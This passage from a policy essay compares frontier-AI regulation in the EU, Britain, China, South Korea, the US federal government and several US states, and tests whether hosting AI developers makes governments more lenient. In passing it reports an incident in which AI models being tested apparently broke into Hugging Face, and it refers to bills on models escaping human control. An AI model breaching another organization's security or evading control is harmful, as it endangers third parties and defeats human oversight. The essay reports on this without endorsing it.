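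The comparison also can't show whether Illinois would have passed a law that its own employers disliked. The developers that must pay for the audits are based elsewhere, and two of the most prominent, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the bill. Illinois therefore risked few local jobs and faced a divided industry. Given that support, a state where either company employs thousands of people might have passed the same audit requirement in 2026.

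## National governments and frontier AI

The European Union regulates American AI companies by setting conditions for selling to its residents, much as Illinois does with Californian companies. It hosts few leading developers, yet it passed a binding law on the risks of the most capable models more than a year before California did. The United States, which hosts most of those developers, has no such federal law, and neither does Britain, the home of Google DeepMind. China hosts many laboratories and was the first of these to regulate generative AI, but mainly to control the content that chatbots produce.

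| | Leading developers based there | First binding rule on general AI models | Main subject | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Many, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | July 2023 | Content | Set by other laws |
| European Union | Few, chiefly Mistral | June 2024 | Transparency, and severe risks from the strongest models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Smaller ones, such as Naver and LG | December 2024 | Transparency, sensitive uses and some model risks | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
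| Britain | Google DeepMind | None | | |
| United States (federal) | Most | None | | |

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of rules for developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. All of these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's list of such risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

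These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Union therefore enacted and applied its rules before California did, but California could punish violations seven months earlier.

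The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to a model (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also fine a developer or bar it from the EU market (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

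The office may not have enough people to use these powers. It has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, but Soares notes that they depend on the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then.

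Many companies meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

This is more market-access leverage than any US state has, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Act covers models that a developer puts on the EU market and excludes research before that point, so it constrains companies less when they only test or use models internally, as with those that broke into Hugging Face. Second, although a regulator with no laboratories to lose has little reason to fear that companies will leave, their home government can retaliate for them. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President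 Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### The French, German and Italian paper of November 2023

The European Union gained would-be AI champions while it was still writing the AI Act, so the negotiations are close to a direct test of how hosting an industry affects regulation. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Mistral started in Paris in April 2023, and investors put millions into Aleph Alpha, a German developer. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on companies that build foundation models.

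By November the Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks, had proposed a stricter tier for "high-impact" models, with adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterward. The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected the proposal, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

About a week later, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier system, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a "model card", in which each developer would describe what its model could do, its limits and how the company had tested it. A governance body could check the cards. There would be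 no penalties at first. Sanctions could follow only after companies had repeatedly broken the code and failed to correct the problem, and officials had then studied how best to respond.

Germany, France and Italy argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the danger lies in how people use it. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that this approach was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Verfassungsblog pointed out that compliance costs would shift from a few model developers to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that build on their models.

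The startups had unusually good access to ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Mistral, which had 22 employees, met one of the Commission's most senior technology officials about two months after its founding. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, O had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant a different system from America's. A year later, he helped organize a letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating applications and not models, which became the German position.

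The startups got only some of what they wanted. After 36 hours of negotiation in December, the Parliament gave up most of the binding duties it had proposed for all foundation models, such as checks on fundamental rights. But the final Act kept two tiers of duties, which the three governments had opposed, and backed both with fines. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold for the stricter tier in March 2024, so the heaviest duties fell at first on an American company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

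This is good evidence for the leniency view, but jobs don't explain it, since a company with 22 employees can't threaten to cut many. France and Germany were protecting an industry they hoped to have, as Arizona did when it courted developers of self-driving cars. A government can apparently be lenient toward an industry before hosting much of it.

Hosting does not explain the whole episode. Italy signed the paper, although no Italian developer played a comparable part. The rules on foundation models were new in 2023, so the three governments were not simply abandoning a long-held position, although Agence Europe called their paper a U-turn. American companies also lobbied, and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft traveled to Europe to meet officials. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people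 involved in the talks had noticed the American companies lobbying less toward the end, as Mistral was making their case.

### What the Union delayed in 2026

The European Union softened the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the timetable for frontier developers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the Union's machinery law.

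In 2025, companies including Lufthansa asked for a two-year pause of both the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and its duties on general-purpose models, according to a letter reported by BeBeez. They got a delay on the high-risk rules only. Europe has many manufacturers, banks and employers that would have to follow the high-risk rules, and few companies that build frontier models. If governments are more lenient toward industries they host, one would expect the delay to fall on the high-risk rules.

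The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. This reason did not apply to developers of general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice and a single regulator in Brussels. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the delay. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so it did not only relax the rules.

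EU member states can still be lenient about the rules they enforce themselves. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised "a lean AI oversight structure clearly focused on the needs of the economy", according to DW. That choice matters less for frontier models because only the Commission supervises them.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain has come close to legislating several times. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators, and said it expected to give them a statutory duty later. That November, after saying that Britain would not rush to regulate, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up a public institute to test frontier models. Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated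 this aim in its first legislative program that July, but introduced no bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation as they sought to align with the Trump administration.

Andy Burnham, the current UK prime minister, answered questions from the chairs of parliamentary committees on 30 November 2026. He said nations must urgently agree that humans will always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

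Burnham's main proposal is a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government also plans cybersecurity reviews and legislation. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

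Britain is better evidence that host countries regulate leniently than that they regulate early. It had the expertise, with DeepMind in London and its own testing institute, and it recognised the risks of frontier AI early, but it responded with summits, testing and principles, none of which binds companies. Two governments of different parties have taken this approach, so party does not explain it.

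Britain may also have held back for reasons other than DeepMind's influence. DeepMind's owner and the other leading developers are American, so a strict British law would mostly bind companies that the US government is keen to defend. Britain would also have less leverage than the European Union because its market is much smaller. An international agreement may therefore work better than a national law, if other countries will sign it. But Britain could pass a modest disclosure law like California's now, without waiting for the G20.

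### China's content rules

China is the clearest example of a host country that adopted a binding rule early. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in China, including foreign companies.

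A provider must keep its service from producing content that endangers national security, undermines the state or contradicts "core socialist values". It must use lawful training data, respect intellectual property and personal information, and act quickly when the service produces illegal content. If the service could shape public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government.

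China's rules are strict about politics but barely address catastrophic risks. They do not require developers to check whether a model could evade their control or help someone make a biological weapon. The government's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework* discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it. California and China have both regulated their own laboratories, but a company could comply fully with either law and still break the other.

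Even the content rules became milder between the first draft and the final text. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final measures ask providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The final version also exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, and adds support for innovation as an aim. California similarly moved from SB 1047 to SB 53, still regulating its industry but with a lighter burden.

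China's early regulation of generative AI probably owes more to its political system than to its laboratories. The state had been regulating online content for decades and already had rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Adding rules for generative AI therefore had a low fixed cost, in Mulligan and Shleifer's terms, and the state didn't have to persuade a legislature.

### South Korea

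South Korea's AI Basic Act is an example of early but mild regulation. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law supports the industry and requires companies to tell people when they are using AI and to manage risks in sensitive uses such as health care. Developers of systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce safety risks, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The training threshold was probably too high to cover Korea's own developers when the law took effect. The largest fine is 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

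### Federal preemption in the United States

The United States hosts more of the leading AI developers than any other country, and its federal government has mainly debated whether the states may regulate them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators then tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

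Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. She had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned it. Tennessee is home to the country music business, and in 2024 it passed a law against using AI to imitate a singer's voice without permission. Preemption could have hurt Nashville's musicians, much as robotaxis could hurt New York's drivers. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to the moratorium.

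President Trump then pursued the same goal without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that kept those laws, and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress.

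An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using authority that Congress gave it, can displace state law. EPIC, the privacy group, has made this argument against each federal move toward preemption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could still have an effect, because a state may avoid a law that might lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

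### Who wants preemption, and why

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before the states, arguing that the bills could slow American companies in their race with China. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have also favored a single national standard. The Trump administration likewise argues that fifty sets of rules are costly and that China will gain from the delay. But in June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, calling it too blunt.

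The complaint that companies face many sets of rules is reasonable for AI laws in general, since states consider thousands of bills on subjects from hiring to chatbots for children. It was weak for frontier developers by mid-2026, because California, New York and Illinois had adopted nearly the same definitions and thresholds. It will become stronger if California passes its December 2026 bills, which could limit the computing power companies use for research. Companies benefit more from federal preemption as their host state's rules become stricter.

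A federal preemption law could also free a company from the rules of California, New York and Illinois together, which moving to another state could not do. In the 1970s, Harvard similarly lobbied Congress for a clause that would have constrained Cambridge's rules on recombinant DNA.

In Congress, California has 52 of the 435 House seats and two of the 100 Senate seats, too few to protect the state's own law. Most members come from places with many AI users and few AI developers. If the leniency view is right, they should be stricter than California's legislature, because their constituents would bear little of the cost. But they also face national lobbying and campaign money, and hear less from researchers at the laboratories. The Senate vote suggests that they are at least unwilling to take away the states' powers without putting anything in their place.

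### The 2026 draft and the next Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years in return for federal rules on companies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are the obvious targets, while rules on how businesses use AI would be less likely to be overridden.

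The draft, which its sponsors called the Great American AI Act, would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois requires one a year. In exchange for preempting state laws, the draft would therefore have imposed stricter outside checks than any state had enacted. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

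That was before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Within days, members of Congress proposed that developers install a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, when Obernolte will lose the chair of the House subcommittee on research and technology and Trahan will be in the majority.

Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. According to *Transformer*, strong federal legislation also became much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, far more votes than Democrats have alone. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote.

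Each side can therefore block the other. Democrats have little reason to accept preemption of state laws without strong federal duties, and Trump has little reason to sign strong duties that leave the state laws in place. A deal would probably combine the two, requiring audits at least as demanding as Illinois's and freeing companies from California's limits on computing power in exchange for accepting a federal inspector. Without a deal, the state laws stay in force, and companies that oppose them will have to rely on the courts.

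## What the cases share, and what they predict for frontier AI

Earlier cases offer some guide to how strict the rules on frontier AI will become, whether or not Congress overrides the state laws. The table compares the strictness of each rule with that of the nearest other rule on the same matter. "None" under exit threats means the sources record no threat.

| Place and rule | Host? | Order | Strictness | Who asked for it | Exit threat | What followed |
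|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, fire insurance | Yes | After Texas and Kansas | Milder than both | Insurers preferred it to full control | None | Strong law in 1921 |
| Cambridge, recombinant DNA, 1977 | Universities only | First | Stricter than federal guidelines | Local biologists and residents | None | Biogen came in 1980 |
| Cambridge, revision, 1981 | Yes | Revision | Wider, but no annual permit decision | Biogen | Yes | The cluster grew |
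| Illinois, biometrics, 2008 | No | First | Strictest | ACLU | Employers, later | Damages cut in 2024 |
| Washington, biometrics, 2017 | Yes | Third | Milder than Illinois | A legislator; lobbyists supplied text | None | Amazon expected little impact |
| California, consumer data, 2018 | Yes | First | Strictest at the time | A ballot campaigner | Yes, by Wiener's account | Tougher initiative in 2020 |
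| Virginia, consumer data, 2021 | Partly | Second | Milder than California | Amazon | None | Trade groups promoted it elsewhere |
| Washington, health data, 2023 | Yes | Among the first | Stricter than Nevada and Connecticut | Legislators, after the abortion ruling | None | Law firms warned of lawsuits |
| Nevada, self-driving cars, 2011 | No | First | Milder than California | Google | None | California followed |
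| California, self-driving cars, from 2012 | Yes | After Nevada | Stricter than Nevada and Arizona | Google | Implied; Uber left briefly | Much of the testing stayed |
| Michigan, self-driving cars, 2016 | Carmakers | Later | Mild for carmakers only | Unclear | None | Software firms had to qualify as manufacturers |
| Arizona, self-driving cars, 2015 | Courting firms | Later | Mildest | Governor Ducey | None | A death in 2018, few changes |
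| Massachusetts, car repair, 2012 and 2020 | No | Ahead of other states | Strict | Garages and parts shops | Two carmakers withheld features | National agreement in 2014 |
| Massachusetts, armed robots, 2026 | Yes | After California's vetoed bill | Severe, but spares local firms | Boston Dynamics and the ACLU | None | Not yet law |
| Delaware, shareholder suits, 2025 | Domicile only | Revision | Milder than its courts' rulings | Supporters worried about revenue | Yes, and some firms left | Most large firms stayed |
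| China, generative AI, 2023 | Yes | First | Strict on content only | Regulators | None | Draft softened before adoption |
| European Union, general models, 2024 | Few firms | Before any US state | Higher fines than any US state | European Parliament | Warnings about competitiveness | Other rules delayed, these kept |
| South Korea, AI, 2024 | Smaller firms | After the EU | Very small fines | Unclear | None | No fines for at least a year |
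| California, frontier AI, 2025 | Yes | First state | Milder than the vetoed bill | Senator Wiener | Yes, in 2024 | Stricter bills in December 2026 |
| New York, frontier AI, 2025 | Partly | Second state | Close to California | Assemblymember Bores | None | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, frontier AI, 2026 | No | Third state | Adds an annual audit | Legislators, with OpenAI's support | None | Audits from 2028 |
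| Britain, frontier AI | Yes | No law yet | None | Labour's 2024 manifesto | None | Plans for an international compact |
| United States, federal | Yes | No law yet | None | Members of Congress | Warnings about China | Fight over preemption |

### How the four views score

The scores below compare hosts with other places, or with other industries in the same place, because the effect of hosting can only be judged by comparison. The leniency column is based only on how strict the rules were, and the early-action column only on the order in which they came. A case is marked "for" the early-but-mild view only if the host was both early and mild. The last column gives the best-documented cause other than the industry's location.

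| Host and comparison | Leniency | Early action | Early but mild | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York insurance, against Texas and Kansas | For | Against | Against | Farmers' strength elsewhere |
| Cambridge in 1977, against federal guidelines | Against | For | Against | Broad local health powers |
| Delaware, against its earlier law | For | – | – | Surprising court rulings |
| California breach notices, 2002 | Unclear | For | Unclear | Theft of state payroll data |
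| California consumer data, 2018 | Against | For | Against | Ballot initiative |
| Washington biometrics, against Illinois | For | Against | Against | Nine years' difference in timing |
| Virginia consumer data, against California | For | For | For | Little documented |
| Washington health data, against Nevada and Connecticut | Against | For | Against | Abortion ruling |
| California self-driving cars, against Nevada and Arizona | Against | Against | Against | California's general habit of regulating |
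| Michigan self-driving cars, against California | For | Unclear | Unclear | Little documented |
| Massachusetts employers, against carmakers | For | – | – | Ballot measures |
| California frontier AI up to November 2026, against Illinois | For | For | For | OpenAI's change of position |
| France and Germany, against the European Parliament | For | – | – | American lobbying |
| Britain, against the EU | For | Against | Against | Wish to align with Washington |
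| China, against the EU | Unclear | For | Unclear | Existing censorship system |
| South Korea, against most countries | For | For | For | Little documented |
| US government, against the EU | For | Against | Against | Party politics |

Eleven cases support the view that places hosting an industry regulate it more leniently, and 4 count against it. The view that they regulate earlier has 8 cases for and 5 against, and the view that they regulate early but mildly has 3 for and 8 against. This last view fits the US frontier AI laws well, so a reader who looked only at AI would overrate it.

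These counts are rough. Several cases overlap, since five concern data and six concern AI. Places that host an industry and never regulate it are also easy to miss, which makes the early-action view look stronger than it is. Almost any event has some cause besides hosting, so cases will rarely count against the other-causes view. The best evidence for that view is the statistical finding that an industry 10% larger than expected faces only about 0.5% more restrictions.

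### Delaware, Cambridge and California

Delaware arguably should not be counted, because it is only a legal domicile. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and San Francisco as the location of its main offices.

How Cambridge fits depends on what counts as the industry. If university research counts, the city was a host in 1977 and regulated strictly. If only commercial biotechnology counts, Cambridge had no industry when it passed its first ordinance, so the test of how it regulated as a host is the 1981 revision, which Biogen helped shape. That revision was fairly early and workable for the company, which brings Cambridge closer to the view that hosts regulate early but mildly.

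California is the hardest state to code. Its legislature passed the strict 2018 privacy law only to head off the ballot initiative, so the law is better evidence of what voters wanted than of what legislators wanted. On frontier AI, the legislature passed the demanding SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. California's score also depends on the date, since the state would no longer be milder than Illinois if it enacted the bills of December 2026.

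These choices change the size of the leniency view's lead but don't remove it. Leaving out Cambridge and judging California's privacy law by its legislature gives 12 cases for and 2 against. Leaving out Delaware and counting California as strict on frontier AI gives 9 for and 5 against.

### What separates strict hosts from mild ones

A harm or outside shock best separates the strict cases from the lenient ones. Washington passed its health-data law after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian. Virginia's privacy law and Washington's biometric law followed no such event. But Arizona changed little after the death in Tempe, and Cambridge acted on fear alone, so harm is neither enough nor always necessary.

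Voters' power to bypass the legislature through ballot initiatives mattered for consumer data law in California and car repair law in Massachusetts. Washington's voters had the same power, but the state still got a weak biometric law. Using that power requires someone to pay for a campaign, as Alastair Mactaggart did in California.

Workers have sided with regulators in only a few cases. Harvard biologists raised the alarm in Cambridge, and employees of AI companies backed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Their support seems to improve a bill's drafting and credibility more than its chances of becoming law.

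It also helps to regulate before the industry is large, as Cambridge did. But France and Germany were lenient even toward startups as small as Mistral because they hoped to develop an industry.

Companies can leave Delaware with a vote and some paperwork, and that ease of leaving explains the Delaware case. It explains little about Washington or Virginia, where companies got mild laws through lobbying and never had to threaten to leave.

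When Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, California had an industry that could not move cheaply and some employees sympathetic to regulation, but there had been no serious incident. By December 2026, the Hugging Face attack had happened and many more employees were asking for rules. These conditions suggest that California's next AI law will be stricter than SB 53.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

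Economists have mostly tested this on factories and pollution rules. *Manufacturing Plant Location* compared new plants across US states from 1963 to 1987 and found fewer in states with stricter pollution regulation, an effect about as large as that of unionization. However, highly polluting industries, which had the most reason to avoid strict states, avoided them no more than other industries did, so manufacturers may have been put off by something else about those states.

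Gray and Shadbegian's *When Do Firms Shift Production Across States to Avoid Environmental Regulation?* (2002) covers existing plants as well as new ones. It uses Census data from 1967 to 1992 to calculate what share of each paper and oil company's output came from each state. Paper companies produced less in stricter states. The effect was concentrated among companies that often broke pollution rules, while those with good compliance records, if anything, slightly preferred strict states.

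The results for oil were weaker, perhaps partly because refineries sell locally and so have less chance to shift production. The average oil shipment traveled 79 miles, compared with 238 for paper.

Gray and Shadbegian also tested an idea close to the leniency view. They expected strict rules to affect an industry less if it dominated a state's economy, because it could negotiate exemptions. In the paper industry, the estimates suggested the opposite, though most were not statistically significant. In the oil industry, concentration in a few companies weakened the effect of strict rules, as they had expected.

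If AI developers behave like paper companies, strict laws would most worry those with weak safety programs. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish safety frameworks, would have less reason to leave. The comparison is imperfect because a paper mill that leaves a state escapes its pollution rules, while an AI developer that left California would still be subject to its AI laws.

### Where AI companies have grown since SB 53

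OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since Newsom signed SB 53, and both have taken more space in the Bay Area. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 in late September 2026. It has nearly a million square feet in the city's Financial District, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will occupy in stages during 2027. *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026) reports a major OpenAI lease in Silicon Valley. AI companies account for 46% of US technology firms' demand for offices, and one San Francisco district has a quarter of it (Dina, 2026, *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*).

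Anthropic has also grown elsewhere. In July 2026 it finalized a lease on a 466,000-square-foot building in Manhattan, where it had occupied 15,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). Seattle DJC's *Anthropic expands footprint at Dexter Yard* (2026) describes the company's expansion in Seattle, and it has also grown in Cambridge, Massachusetts. New York had already passed a frontier AI law, while Washington and Massachusetts had not. The company seems to have chosen these places for their researchers and customers rather than their laws.

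None of this shows how companies would respond to a law that limits their research, because SB 53 costs them very little. Anthropic's 5,300 employees include some outside California, and the AI boom would have filled offices under almost any rules.

After Anthropic leased a warehouse in San Francisco's Mission District, city supervisor Jackie Fielder proposed restricting AI laboratories in industrial areas over concerns about displacement and lost jobs, according to *SF Leaders Consider Restricting AI Labs In Industrial Districts* (Maxwell, 2026). The mayor had declared a rent emergency in September, after rents rose 14% between March and July. Zoning does not address catastrophic risk, but higher rents give some residents of a host city their own reason to resist the industry.

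But California's dependence on a few companies pushes it toward leniency. Kaufman reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received more than half of the venture capital invested in the state in 2026. Losing either would hurt the state, and Delaware's legislators gave way when far less was at stake.

### Predictions for 2027

The table shows what the views predict for pending decisions. Where it gives no deadline, the test period runs through the end of 2027.

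| Pending decision | Prediction | View behind it | Outcome that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1 and SB 27 | Legislators let companies choose their evaluators and drop the limits on computing | Leniency | California enacts state-assigned evaluators or a binding computing limit |
| California's AB 1 and SB 27 | California is the first US state to put evaluators inside laboratories | Early action | Another state does so first, or California's bill fails |
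| California's AB 1 and SB 27 | California extends SB 53 to models in training and adds little else | Early but mild | California passes a law that the leading companies oppose to the end |
| New York and Illinois amendments | Illinois keeps its audit, and New York still requires none | Leniency | New York requires audits, or Illinois weakens its own before they start in 2028 |
| Congress | A federal law overrides the states and demands less than Illinois does | Leniency | A federal law requires audits at least as strict as Illinois's |
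| Congress | Divided government prevents any frontier AI law before 2029 | Other causes | President Trump signs one |
| EU enforcement | The Commission opens its first formal case against an American developer | Leniency | It opens none, or takes on a European company first |
| EU enforcement | Too few staff and American pressure prevent any fine | Other causes | The Commission fines a leading developer |
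| A British bill | Britain passes at most a disclosure law | Leniency | Britain makes testing before release compulsory |

California is the most useful test because the views disagree most about it. OpenAI has already asked for the kind of law that the early-but-mild view predicts. In August 2026 it proposed that SB 53 cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could defeat another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack but falls far short of the state-assigned evaluators and emergency orders in AB 1. One of the December bills would go further still, making developers criminally liable if their models escape human control,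 Focal News reports.

AB 1 will probably become law in some form, since the Assembly speaker and the attorney general back it. Mowshowitz expects it to pass in similar form. SB 27's computing limits seem less likely to survive because they would directly slow the companies' research. If AB 1 passes intact and SB 27 fails, that would count against the leniency view on evaluators but support it on computing limits.

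If AB 1 survives intact, we still won't know whether that was because California hosts the industry or because of the summer's incidents. Comparing California with New York would help somewhat, since Hugging Face is based in New York and legislators there also knew about the attack. If New York and Illinois tighten their laws as much as California does, the incidents are the simpler explanation. If only California does, its expertise and closeness to the companies probably mattered.

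The leniency view's prediction for federal law is already doubtful, because the bipartisan draft of June 2026 combined preemption with more frequent audits than Illinois requires. The newsletter *Transformer* judged strong federal legislation much more likely after November's elections, but neither it nor Mowshowitz gives a probability.

European enforcement is a weaker test because most of the companies under the stricter rules are American. The first case would probably be against an American company even if the Commission treated everyone alike. A better sign of leniency would be the Commission ignoring a breach by Mistral after pursuing an American company for the same kind of breach.

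The leniency view's prediction for Britain is the safest in the table, because Burnham has already put international principles ahead of a domestic bill. If it came true, that would be little evidence for the view, but compulsory testing would be a surprise.

### Where rules appear first and where the strictest ones end up

The first place to regulate a technology has often not been the strictest. Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars, but California wrote tougher rules. California passed the first state law on frontier AI, and Illinois went further by requiring an audit. Cambridge was both first and strictest on recombinant DNA, as was Illinois on biometrics. In both places, the companies that might have fought the rules were absent or not yet organized.

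The simple model of a state's costs and benefits also predicts that a large host will act first if it sees more benefit in a rule than others do, but that a place bearing little of the cost will want a stricter rule.

New kinds of rules for frontier AI will probably appear first in California, at least within the United States. Its legislators already have detailed bills on evaluators and computing, and they hear about problems from people inside the laboratories. The largest fines will probably remain in the European Union, if the AI Office manages to impose them. Illinois will have the strictest outside checks of any state from 2028, unless Massachusetts or California passes its pending bill first.

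A federal law could change this by replacing the strictest state rules with its own.
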